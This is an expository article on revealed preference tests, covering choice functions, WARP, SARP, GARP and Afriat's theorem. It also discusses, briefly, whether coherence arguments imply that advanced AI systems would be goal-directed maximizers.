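# Revealed Preference Tests: What It Takes to Show That an Agent Maximizes

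## What it means to say an agent maximizes, and when it says nothing

A revealed preference test checks whether a record of choices could have come from an agent that maximizes a single utility function. Such an agent has a fixed ranking of its options and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Economists devised these tests for consumers, whose preferences they could not observe directly. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on purchases alone. Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's condition from pairs of purchases to chains of them in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases and build a utility function for any list that passes. Researchers have recently begun applying the same tests to language models.

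A choice set (or "menu", when the options form a short list) is the collection of options available to the agent on one occasion. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes an agent's behavior by a choice function, a rule that picks one option from every choice set the agent might face. Specifying one takes a lot of information. For a woman looking for work, it includes the job she would take if every job in the world were open to her, and the job she would take from any smaller set of offers. A utility function assigns each option a number, higher for options the agent prefers. It rationalizes a set of choices if each choice has the highest utility among the options available.

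Only the ranking of the options matters here. If tea has utility 3, coffee 2 and water 1, an analyst can change the numbers to 100, 7 and −4 without changing any choice, so the numbers don't measure how much more the agent likes tea than coffee. Sizes do matter when the agent chooses among gambles. The definition also doesn't limit what the agent can like. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that someone who always picks the option that causes her the most pain is rational in this sense.

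The usual rival to maximizing is satisficing. In 1955 Herbert Simon, who doubted that people have the time or knowledge to find the best option, described an agent that settles for one that is good enough. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order. She hires the first candidate who reaches a threshold on her measure of quality, or the last candidate if nobody does. She never compares two good candidates, and she may never meet the best one. Although her rule sounds nothing like maximizing, her choices may still look the same as a maximizer's.

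A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software draws a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The model receives the options, their order and any role it is to play as words in the prompt.

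### When every choice fits

Suppose a guest picks tea from a tray of tea, coffee and water. A utility function that ranks tea highest explains her choice. If she had picked coffee, a function that ranks coffee highest would have explained that too, so a single choice can never be evidence against maximization. Her choices from every possible menu of the three drinks, taken together, can be. She has three ways to choose from the full tray and two ways to choose from each of the three pairs, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein count only six that a ranking rationalizes, one for each order of the three drinks. With four drinks, there are 20,736 possible choice functions and 24 rankings.

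The claim that the guest maximizes can rule out nearly everything she might do if her ranking has no ties and stays the same from menu to menu, and if tea counts as the same option wherever it appears. If any one of these conditions fails, the claim rules out nothing.

Allowing ties is the easiest way to make the claim that an agent maximizes true of any behavior. If every option has utility 0, whatever the guest takes is tied for the highest utility on the tray, so all 24 choice functions pass. Osborne and Rubinstein rule this out by definition, requiring the chosen option to be the unique best one. That is a strong requirement, since people are sometimes indifferent between two drinks. Tests on spending rule it out with a milder assumption, that the agent prefers more to less.

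A utility function that may change with the menu can also fit any choices. For an option x in a choice set A, let u(x, A) = 1 if the agent takes x from A, and 0 otherwise. Every choice maximizes this function, because it only records what the agent chose. No analyst would propose it outright, but analysts come close when they attribute one choice to a taste for comfort, the next to a taste for thrift and a third to boredom with both.

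*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) measures how much switching between rankings is needed to explain an agent's choices. It allows the analyst several rankings and requires only that, for each choice set, at least one of them places the agent's choice above everything else available. The smallest number of rankings that meets this requirement measures how far the agent is from ordinary maximization, which needs only one. If there are N options, N rankings can explain any choices, because the analyst can write one ranking for each option, with that option on top, and explain each choice after the fact by the ranking that favors it.

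Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choice function over N options. Let b be an option that the agent does not take from the full set. For every other option a, write a ranking with a first and b second. When the agent takes a, the ranking headed by a explains it. When the agent takes b, the choice set must lack some option x, and the ranking headed by x explains the choice because b is the best option left. With three drinks, two rankings are therefore enough for any of the 24 choice functions. So an analyst who may switch rankings freely can explain any agent's choices. The bound is close to the best possible, since the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero as N grows.

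The number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices measures how far she is from maximizing, not how disorderly her behavior is. An agent who always takes the second-best option follows a regular rule, and she needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, where N is the total number of options. That is three rankings for eight options and ten for a thousand. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-to-right scale follows an equally regular rule but needs more than N − 6√N rankings, which is over 9,400 for ten thousand candidates. Kalai and colleagues concede that these rankings fit no intuitive explanation of the voter's behavior. Her behavior can be described briefly, but not in terms of ranking the candidates.

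### Utility over whole histories

A third way to empty the claim that an agent maximizes has caused the most argument, because people worried about advanced AI had relied heavily on the word "maximizer". They started from coherence arguments, which show that if an agent's choices break certain rules, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and is certain to do better in at least one situation. They reasoned that a highly capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility (the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and a powerful maximizer with slightly wrong goals sounds dangerous.

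Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that looking like a maximizer does not constrain an agent's behavior. Suppose we know any agent's entire policy, meaning the action it would take after each possible history h of the world so far. Define a utility function on pairs of a history and an action by U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can collect more, so the agent maximizes U. The construction works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions, one for each history. Shah argues that few people would call any of these goal-directed, and that there is no particular way to exploit them either.

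Many coherence arguments rely on the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives expected utility maximization from a few axioms about choices between gambles. Shah notes that when the agent's actions determine the future with certainty, most of those axioms impose no constraint, and the remaining requirement is that preferences over outcomes be transitive. If an outcome is an entire history of the world, that requirement can always be met by ranking the history that happened above the ones that did not.

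The theorem rules out more behavior when an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one time. If an agent pays a dollar for each of three swaps and ends up with the object it started with, no consistent ranking of objects and cash can explain its trades. Economists call this a money pump. A ranking of histories can explain the same trades by putting that sequence at the top. Shah does not assume that an AI system will have preferences over snapshots, since such preferences leave out much that people care about.

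Replies to Shah have mostly accepted the logic and disputed its importance. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses a link between coherence and goals. Some utility function fits any object, so saying that one fits a system is a much weaker claim than saying that one is a useful model of it. This seems right. The twitching robot's utility function over histories, for example, is as long as a full list of its twitches, and nobody could have written it down without first knowing them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes goal-directed behavior to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, and argues against Shah that coherence arguments do push toward such behavior.

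There can be a push toward preferences over outcomes even if the axioms don't entail them, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence. The push has to come from something other than the axioms, plausibly training. Developers who score an agent on what it achieves will mark it down for spending money on trades that return it to where it started, and training then removes the habit. This is a good reason to expect agents trained on outcomes to have preferences over outcomes, but it relies on an empirical premise about how people build agents, which Shah had set aside for separate discussion.

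The dispute is less troubling for someone running a test than it looks, because she does not have to guess whether the agent cares about histories. She decides beforehand that the options are, say, bundles of goods, and asks whether one ranking of bundles accounts for the choices. If none does, the agent does not maximize a function of bundles, though it may still maximize a function of something else.

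### What has to stay the same

The claim that an agent maximizes rules out some patterns of choice only if one utility function applies to all the choice sets and the description of an option does not depend on the menu. A tester imposes the first restriction by looking for a single function that fits all the recorded choices. The second is harder to impose, because the recorded choices do not determine when two options are the same.

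Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives the standard hard case. After dinner, a fruit basket with one apple left reaches a guest. She would enjoy the apple but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If there were two apples, she would take one. Call the options "nothing", "this apple" and "that apple". She takes nothing from {nothing, this apple}, so any ranking that fits must place "nothing" above "this apple". She takes this apple from {nothing, this apple, that apple}, so the ranking must also place "this apple" above "nothing". No utility function over the three options rationalizes both choices, so she would fail the test even though everyone at the table understands her behavior.

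We can remove the conflict by treating taking the last apple and taking an apple while others remain as different acts. The guest's choices then fit a ranking that puts an apple with others remaining first, nothing second and the last apple third. The two choices we have don't show whether this ranking is a discovery about the guest or only a way of protecting the theory. "The last apple" occurs only in the smaller menu, so any choices from these two menus would have fit the repaired theory.

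We can test the repaired theory by offering the guest more baskets. The new ranking puts taking nothing above taking the last apple in every choice set, which implies that she won't take the last apple when there is also a biscuit on the table. If she does, the repaired theory fails too. If an analyst instead labels each option by its occasion, such as "the apple at this dinner" and "the apple at that one", no option comes up twice and no two choices can conflict. His ranking then only records her choices, as the transcript of ones and zeros did.

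Sometimes the menu changes what the agent knows rather than what the act means to her. In a story from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which Osborne and Rubinstein repeat, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered salmon or steak and orders salmon. When the waiter returns to say that there are also snails and frog's legs, the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits these choices, but the longer menu tells the diner something about the food, because a kitchen that prepares frog's legs can probably cook a good steak. Osborne and Rubinstein recover a ranking by treating high-quality and low-quality steak as separate dishes. The diner ranks high-quality steak first, then salmon, low-quality steak, snails and frog's legs. Sen's guest, by contrast, knows the apple equally well in both baskets.

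A theory can still be testable when its descriptions of the options refer to the menu. No ranking of candidates fits a voter who always picks the median one, but she is an ordinary maximizer if we describe her options as positions, such as "the median" and "one to the left of the median", and let her rank those. The positions depend on who else is standing, but they recur from one election to the next, so her choices could refute the theory. If she had taken the median of five candidates and later the leftmost of three, who is one to the left of the median, no ranking of positions would fit. Requiring descriptions to ignore the menu is therefore the safe rule, but the looser requirement behind it is that the tester should settle the descriptions before seeing the choices, and that the same descriptions should recur across menus.

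The same option can also be described in two ways. Osborne and Rubinstein asked visitors to a website to choose between two roulette wheels, A and B, each with a table of prizes and probabilities. About 51% of some 4,000 people took A. In another question, people chose between wheels C and D, and 93% took D. But C was A with one of its losing colors split into two, and D was B with one of its winning colors split into two. If the options are the wheels, the two questions are the same and a large share of people answered inconsistently. If the options are the printed tables, there are four different options and no one was inconsistent. Economists nearly always take the first view, because the split doesn't change the chance of any prize. When an agent receives every option as text, the designer of each test has to make that decision again.

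Kalai and colleagues, agreeing with Sen, hold that if the description of the options leaves out an agent's motives, values or conventions, the analyst should add them whether or not the choices violate anything. This is a useful principle for deciding when to redescribe the options. A description of the apple that mentions manners is legitimate if we have grounds to think the guest has manners, and those grounds should be independent of the violation we want to explain away.

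### What a claim rules out

The empirical content of a claim is the set of possible observations that it rules out. Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya defined this idea formally in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014). A theory may assert things that no observations could refute. On their definition, its empirical content is what remains when the theory is weakened just enough that everything it still asserts can be refuted. They prove that this remainder can always be written as axioms of a single form, each forbidding some combination of basic observations.

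The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) has exactly this form for an agent who makes one choice from each menu. For any two different options x and y, it rules out the agent both taking x when y was available and taking y when x was available. Economists also routinely assume that the agent can rank any two options, but no finite record of choices could refute this, because a missing comparison may be one the agent was never asked to make. The assumption is part of the theory but adds nothing to its testable content.

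Whether the claim that an agent maximizes rules anything out depends on which choice sets the agent has faced. If it chose once from each of {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}, maximization is compatible with all eight possible records. If the pairs were instead {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, maximization with a strict ranking would rule out two of the eight possible records, the ones that form a cycle (a over b, b over c and c over a, or the reverse). A test can therefore refute maximization only if some of its choice sets overlap.

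Claims other than maximization can also be tested. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) discusses a traveler who first eliminates every hotel for which another has more stars and a lower price, then applies a more complicated rule to the hotels that remain. The traveler's choices can violate the ranking test, but they still satisfy another condition. If adding an option makes the traveler abandon an earlier choice for something other than the new option, the traveler never takes that earlier choice from any menu containing the added option. Of the 24 choice functions on three options, 12 satisfy this condition, namely the six rankings and six more in which the choices from pairs form a cycle. The two-stage procedure therefore rules out 12 of the 24, while maximization is a stronger claim because it rules out 18.

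### Choosing as if, and computing a maximum

Two theories can explain behavior very differently and still allow exactly the same choices. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who has a clear notion of what makes him happy, but who picks the option that would make him least happy from every menu. Perhaps there is a fault in his "operating system", or he follows a rule of thumb unrelated to his desires. If h(x) is the happiness that option x would bring him, the function −h rationalizes everything he does. Rubinstein and Salant even suppose that an instrument can measure his happiness, but without it, no test on his choices could distinguish him from a man who successfully pursues what he wants. They think it would be absurd to treat the ranking recovered from his choices as a guide to his well-being.

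An agent's *behavioral preferences* are the ranking that fits its choices, and its *mental preferences* are its own attitude to the options. Standard economics assumes that the two coincide. A test of choices can show only whether behavioral preferences exist. Some mental preferences have no counterpart in any choice. For example, two players may each prefer both doing *a* to both doing *b*, but neither ever faces that choice because neither controls what the other does.

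Passing the test also doesn't show that an agent computes a maximum. As Osborne and Rubinstein say, people rarely work out the best option according to a ranking, and economists model them as maximizers because they often behave as if they did. A lookup table that lists tea for every menu containing tea, and coffee for every other menu containing coffee, passes without comparing anything. Conversely, a program that does compute a maximum can fail if its estimate of each option's value varies slightly between runs. Shah describes a possible agent that predicts the future very accurately in one part of its workings while its actions depend on another part. He also thinks we can infer goals from maximizing much more safely when we know that the agent represents its utility function explicitly, since such a function has to be fairly simple. We can't learn from choices alone whether an agent represents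 its utility function this way.

If we treat the agent as a robot that receives a menu and returns an option, without referring to minds, then according to Rubinstein and Salant rationalizability is a property of procedures. It means that the result does not depend on the steps by which the agent chooses. Suppose a robot returns a from {a, b, c} and b from {a, b}. If it chooses from all three options at once, it returns a. If it first considers whether to take c, rejects it, and then chooses between a and b, it returns b. A robot whose choices fit a ranking returns the same option either way.

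Better records can answer some questions about how an agent chooses. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, an agent receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that the agent prefers A to B, but the agent ignores the files' contents and takes whichever is on top. As long as the files are in alphabetical order, its choices fit a ranking of the candidates perfectly. If the files are shuffled, the ranking no longer fits, but the rule "take the top one" still predicts every choice. The observer could have discovered this by recording the order of the files along with the names.

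## Consistency tests for choices from short lists of options

Economists test whether one ranking accounts for a record of choices by checking whether the choices conflict with one another. They have worked out which conflicts make a ranking impossible and proved that a ranking exists whenever those conflicts are absent. Trying every ranking soon becomes impractical, since ten options have 3,628,800 rankings. The conflicts an analyst has to look for depend on which menus the agent has faced.

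### Contraction and the weak axiom

Sen's property alpha requires that an agent who takes x from a menu A also take x from any smaller menu drawn from A that still contains x. A guest who takes tea when offered tea, coffee and water must still take tea when offered only tea and coffee, because any ranking that puts tea first among the three also puts it above coffee. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, calls the property contraction and traces it to Herman Chernoff in 1954, with a forerunner in the work of John Nash.

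WARP can detect conflicts that alpha misses when some menus are missing from the record. Suppose the guest takes tea from {tea, coffee, water} and coffee from {tea, coffee, juice}. This violates WARP, because she took tea when she could have had coffee, and coffee when she could have had tea. Alpha doesn't apply to these two choices, because neither tray contains the other. But if we also offer her just tea and coffee, she has to violate alpha, because taking tea conflicts with her choice from the juice tray and taking coffee conflicts with her choice from the water tray. So for an agent that takes one option from each menu, alpha and WARP are equivalent if the record includes every pair.

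Violations of alpha are easy to produce in people. Osborne and Rubinstein asked visitors to their website to choose between camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. Another question added camera C, with a rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels. About 1,300 people answered each question. With two cameras, 48% chose A and 52% chose B. With all three, 30% chose A, 68% chose B and 2% chose C.

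Consider a buyer who takes camera A from the pair {A, B} and camera B from the list {A, B, C}. Since she took B from the longer list, alpha requires her to take B from the pair as well, so taking A violates it. She also violates WARP, because she took A when B was available and B when A was available. No ranking fits both choices, since it would have to place A above B and B above A. If she had taken C from the list of three, she would have violated neither condition, because ranking C first, A second and B third fits both choices.

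If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 in every 100 switched from A to B, because B gained 16 points that could only have come from people who had taken A. Camera C is worse than B on both counts but beats A on megapixels. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that C draws attention to B, or that B's advantage over C gives people a reason to pick B that they don't have for picking A. The diner could infer something about the steak from seeing frog's legs on the menu, but it is hard to see what a buyer could have inferred from C about the quality of A or B.

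### When the agent has faced every menu

Alpha and WARP are necessary for a ranking to fit. Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Sen in 1971 showed that WARP is also sufficient if the record covers every menu. As Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, states the result, choices satisfy WARP if and only if some complete and transitive ranking rationalizes them. (A ranking is complete if it compares every two options, and transitive if x ranks at least as high as z whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z.)

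Suppose an agent takes one option from each menu and a ranking fits her choices. If she takes x when y is available, x ranks above y. She then can't take y when x is available, so her choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP).

If WARP holds, we can rank the options as Osborne and Rubinstein do. Let a₁ be the agent's choice from the full set, a₂ her choice once a₁ is removed, a₃ her choice once a₁ and a₂ are removed, and so on to the last option, and rank the options in that order. For any menu A, let aₘ be its highest-ranked option. Everything in A was available when she chose aₘ for the ranking. If she chose some other option y from A, she would have chosen aₘ when y was available and y when aₘ was available, which WARP rules out. So she chooses the highest-ranked option from every menu.

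The proof also shows how few choices an analyst needs to recover the ranking. With four drinks, the analyst needs only the agent's choice from the full set, then from the three drinks that remain, then from the last two. The ranking then predicts the agent's choices from the other eight of the eleven menus with two or more drinks.

### Ties and the property beta

Up to now the agent has taken exactly one option from each menu. If she may name several options as acceptable, alpha still applies to each of them, but it no longer guarantees a ranking. Suppose the guest accepts either tea or coffee when those are the only drinks, but only tea when water is also available. Alpha allows this, but no ranking fits, because if tea and coffee are tied, adding water can't make one acceptable and the other not. Sen's property beta rules this out by requiring that if x and y are both acceptable from a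 menu, then after adding options to that menu, either both are still acceptable or neither is.

Dean's lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, prove that when the record covers every menu, a utility function rationalizes the choices exactly when alpha and beta both hold. The proof ranks x at least as good as y if x is acceptable from {x, y}. The hard step is to show that this ranking is transitive. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but only z is acceptable from {x, z}. The agent must accept something from {x, y, z}. If she accepts x, alpha makes x acceptable from {x, z}, which contradicts the assumption. If she accepts y, alpha makes y acceptable from {x, y}, where x is also acceptable, so beta makes x acceptable from all three, which is already ruled out. If she accepts z, the same argument applied to {y, z} makes y acceptable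 from all three, which is also ruled out. Since she must accept something, x must be acceptable from {x, z}, and the ranking is transitive.

When the agent takes only one option from each menu, the record never shows two options chosen together, so beta rules nothing out. A guest who is indifferent between tea and coffee might take tea from the pair and coffee from the full tray. Her choices would violate WARP, even though a ranking with a tie describes her preferences. The tester can't excuse the violation by assuming a tie, because that would excuse every other violation too. The tester could ask the guest to name all the drinks she would accept, but Dean warns that such answers are not easy to observe.

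### Two ways to fail

WARP guarantees that the agent's choices from pairs form a ranking and that her choices from longer menus follow that ranking. Schenone replaces WARP with two axioms, one for each guarantee.

Axiom τ (tau) is a transitivity condition on pairs. If the agent accepts only x from {x, z}, and z is acceptable from {y, z}, then she accepts only x from {x, y}. Axiom ρ (rho) relates longer menus to pairs. It requires that x be acceptable from a menu containing y exactly when x is acceptable both from {x, y} and from the menu without y. Schenone proves that τ holds if and only if the choices from pairs form a ranking, and that ρ holds if and only if an option is acceptable from a menu exactly when it is acceptable from its pair with every other option on that menu.

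Each axiom can fail while the other holds. In pairwise choices, one of Schenone's shoppers picks apples over bananas, kiwis or dates, treats bananas and kiwis as equal, and ranks dates last. Offered all four fruits, the shopper accepts apples or dates. The pairwise choices form a consistent ranking, so τ holds, but accepting dates contradicts that ranking, so ρ fails. Another decision maker, choosing a vacation, accepts only Amsterdam when the alternative is Brussels, but accepts either option when Korea is paired with either city. Offered all three, this person accepts Amsterdam or Korea. That choice follows from the pairwise choices, so ρ holds. But τ fails, because if Korea is level with both cities, the cities should be level with each other.

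For single choices, a plain pass or fail would mix two kinds of failure. Of the 24 possible patterns of choice from three options, 18 fit no ranking. In 12 of them, the choices from pairs form a ranking, but the choice from all three isn't its top option. The camera buyer's choices follow one of these patterns if she would take A over C and B over C, so a tester looking for the cause should examine how the longer list affects her choice. In the other six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, so they fit no ranking whatever the agent chooses from all three. A cycle violates ρ as well as τ, because whichever option the agent takes from all three loses to another in a pair.

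### When some menus are missing

Testers rarely observe a choice from every possible menu. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and twenty form over a million. When some menus are missing, choices can satisfy WARP even though no ranking of the options fits them.

Suppose the only menus are the three pairs from x, y and z, and the agent takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. Dean uses this example to show that choices can satisfy WARP and alpha even though no ranking fits them. The choices form a cycle, but WARP applies only when two menus share at least two options, and alpha applies only when one menu contains another. If we add the menu {x, y, z}, any option the agent takes from it violates WARP. Taking x, for example, conflicts with her taking z over x. She passes the original tests only because she was never offered all three options. Tyson quotes the philosopher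 Hans Herzberger, who called this kind of success "gerrymandered satisfaction" of a theory's requirements.

The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) closes the gap by covering chains of choices. If the agent took x when y was available, y when z was available, and so on down to w, then she never takes w from a menu that contains x. When she takes a single option from each of finitely many menus, SARP is enough to guarantee that some ranking explains all her choices. One can test SARP by drawing an arrow from each option the agent took to every other option on the same menu. SARP holds exactly when no path along the arrows leads back to its start. In that case some option has no arrow pointing at it, because tracing arrows backwards through a finite list without repeating an option has to stop somewhere. Placing that option at the top, removing it with its arrows, and repeating with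 the rest produces a ranking in which every option the agent took stands above everything she passed over for it.

In 1966, Marcel Richter gave the corresponding condition for agents who accept several options. His congruence axiom rules out a chain that leads from x down to y together with a menu from which the agent accepts y and rejects x. Congruence is necessary and sufficient for a ranking to explain the choices, whether the options are bundles of goods or anything else (*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a 2024 survey). Dean calls the same condition GARP, a name more often used for the test on budgets.

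A tester can rely on WARP if the menus offered include every pair and every set of three options, which for ten options means 165 menus. If the agent's choices from all the pairs contain a cycle of any length, they contain a cycle of three options, and her choice from the menu of those three then violates WARP. Longer menus are still worth including because they can reveal violations that don't appear in menus of two or three. Schenone describes an agent who takes x over y from the pair, and again when either z or w is added, but accepts y when both are added.

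The menus offered in an experiment affect which inconsistencies WARP can detect. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analyze an experiment by Paola Manzini in which members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters, chose among five ponchos. The menus were all ten pairs, all five menus of four and the full set, with no menus of three. Suppose a knitter always takes poncho a if it is there, and b if a is missing, but in pairs chooses c over d, d over e, and e over c. Every larger menu contains a or b, so her cycle never conflicts with her choices there, and she satisfies WARP but violates SARP.

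### How many patterns a single ranking rules out

Counting the choice patterns that fit a ranking shows how much the claim that an agent maximizes rules out. A menu of k options allows k different choices, so the number of possible patterns is the product of the menu sizes. If an agent chooses once from every menu that can be formed from three options, 6 of the 24 possible patterns (25%) fit a ranking. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 (about 0.12%) do.

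The share depends on which menus are in the record as well as on the number of options.

| Options | Menus in the record | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | the three pairs | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | all four menus | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | two pairs with no option in common | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | all six pairs | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 4 | all six pairs and the full set | 256 | 24 | 9.4% |
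| 4 | all eleven menus | 20,736 | 24 | 0.12% |
| 5 | all pairs, all fours and the full set | 5,242,880 | 120 | 0.0023% |
| 5 | all 26 menus | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | 4 in 10 billion |

When no two menus share more than one option, every pattern of choices fits some ranking unless the menus form a cycle, as the three pairs drawn from three options do. Once the record includes every pair, the choices from pairs fix the ranking, and the ranking fixes what the agent must choose from any further menu. Adding a menu of k options then multiplies the number of possible patterns by k but leaves the number that fit a ranking unchanged, which divides the share that fit by k. A long menu therefore makes the test stricter than a short one does, provided the agent has already chosen from every pair of options in it.

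Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, calculate that the share of possible choice patterns that fit some ranking is 6 × 10⁻²⁶ for all menus drawn from six options. They also show why this share must approach zero as the number of options grows. A ranking that fits all of an agent's choices also fits her choices from any subset of the options. Suppose a large set is split into groups of three. Choices within one group don't restrict choices within another, and only a quarter of the patterns within each group fit a ranking. With ten groups, at most (1/4)¹⁰ of the patterns can fit, or about one in a million. The same argument works for any theory whose restrictions carry over to subsets, and they apply it to thirteen models of choice, including the ordinary ranking. They caution that their figures assume the agent faces every possible menu, which hardly ever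 happens.

Theories that relax the assumption of a single ranking differ greatly in how many choice patterns they rule out. *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) shows that the 20,736 patterns on four options reduce to 864 if patterns that differ only in the names of the options count as the same. Only one of the 864 fits a single ranking. Shortlisting, in which the agent eliminates options by one criterion and chooses among the rest by another, allows 11, or about 1.3%. It is equivalent to the hotel traveler's two-stage procedure, which allowed half of the patterns on three options. Under limited attention, the agent applies a fixed ranking only to the options she notices, and removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. This theory allows 324 of the 864 patterns, or 37.5%.

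In a second experiment by Manzini, knitters chose among four dresses from all eleven menus. Akgün and Gerasimou find that a single ranking fits the choices of 195 of the 277 participants (70.4%), compared with an expected 0.3 or so if all 277 had chosen at random. For the five ponchos, a ranking fits 169 of 336 participants (50.3%), and a random chooser would be even less likely to pass. The participants were mostly older women choosing between knitted garments, so the percentages may not carry over to other people or goods, but they are strong evidence that many of these participants had stable rankings.

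Of the 82 participants whose choices among dresses fit no ranking, shortlisting explains 4 exactly and limited attention explains 75. Limited attention explains so many partly because it allows more than a third of all patterns. It is often impossible to tell from the choices alone which departure from a ranking took place. When an agent's choices from pairs form the cycle above and she takes x from all three, Akgün and Gerasimou count 12 versions of shortlisting and 11 of limited attention that fit. In one version of shortlisting, y eliminates z whenever both are present, and the agent then ranks z first, x second and y last. In one version of limited attention, she ranks x first, y second and z last, but fails to notice x when the menu is {x, z}.

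## Consistency tests for spending decisions: GARP and Afriat's theorem

A budget is also a choice set. Suppose a shopper has $10 in a shop where tea costs $2 a cup and coffee costs $1. Her options are bundles such as (4, 2), which means four cups of tea and two of coffee. If the shop sells only whole cups, she can afford 36 bundles, counting the empty one, so a single purchase compares the bundle she buys with 35 others. A choice from a menu of four drinks gives only three comparisons. If she can buy any fraction of a cup, one purchase compares her bundle with infinitely many others.

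### Why the agent has to want more

Economists assume local nonsatiation to rule out a utility function that gives every bundle the same number. The condition requires that for every bundle there is another, as close to it as we like, that the agent strictly prefers. An agent who always wants more of everything meets this condition, and so does one who dislikes tea but always wants more coffee.

Suppose the shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost less. Under this condition, some bundle z is strictly better than y and close enough to y that she could have afforded it too. She bought x instead, so x is at least as good as z and therefore strictly better than y. If y would have cost exactly as much as x, z might have been too expensive, so we know only that x is at least as good as y.

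Local nonsatiation also implies that the agent spends her whole budget, since otherwise she could have afforded something slightly better. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique 2019) points out that the tests take the agent's income to be whatever she spent, which is sometimes questionable. If an experimenter gives a subject $10 and she spends only $8, even though she can't keep the rest, she has already violated this condition, but a record of only prices and purchases won't show it.

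### What GARP forbids

The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x, and xₜ is the bundle the agent bought on occasion t, when prices were pₜ. The bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to another bundle y if y cost no more at those prices (pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ). The preference is strict if y cost less. If x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is indirectly revealed preferred to x₃, and the same goes for longer chains.

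The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₜ did not cost strictly less than xₛ when the agent bought xₛ. Any maximizer with locally nonsatiated preferences satisfies GARP. Each choice in the chain is at least as good for her as the next, so xₜ is at least as good as xₛ. If xₜ had cost strictly less than xₛ when she bought xₛ, then xₛ would be strictly better than xₜ, a contradiction.

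Suppose the shopper buys (4, 2) when tea costs $2 and coffee $1. A week later tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and she buys (2, 4). She spends $10 each time and buys more of the more expensive drink. At the first week's prices, (2, 4) would have cost only $8, so (4, 2) is strictly revealed preferred to it. At the second week's prices, (4, 2) would have cost only $8, so (2, 4) is also strictly revealed preferred to (4, 2). The two purchases violate GARP, and no utility function that satisfies local nonsatiation fits them.

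These purchases could conflict because the change in relative prices made the edges of the two budgets cross. If only her income had changed, the smaller budget would have lain entirely inside the larger one. An agent who spends everything would then buy a bundle from the larger budget that she couldn't have afforded with the smaller one, so the two purchases couldn't contradict each other. Testers therefore have to vary relative prices, not just income.

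GARP is more lenient than SARP because it allows ties. At the first week's prices, (2, 6) and (3, 4) both cost $10. A shopper who buys one on Monday and the other on Tuesday violates SARP but not GARP, since she may be indifferent between them. SARP is the right test for the stronger claim that the agent has a single best bundle in every budget.

### Afriat's theorem

GARP is plainly necessary for an agent to be a maximizer of this kind. Afriat's theorem shows that it is also sufficient. For any finite list of purchases, with positive prices and goods that come in any quantity, four statements are equivalent:

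1. Some locally nonsatiated preference ranking rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each purchase and every λₜ greater than zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every two purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

The conditions in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. We can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle the agent bought on occasion t, and λₜ as the extra utility that one more dollar would have brought her then. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t on that occasion. So the utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most λₜ times this extra cost.

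The inequalities for the shopper's tea and coffee are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, because each bundle cost $2 less than the other at the prices the shopper faced when buying the other. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive. Adding the inequalities around a longer cycle produces the same contradiction.

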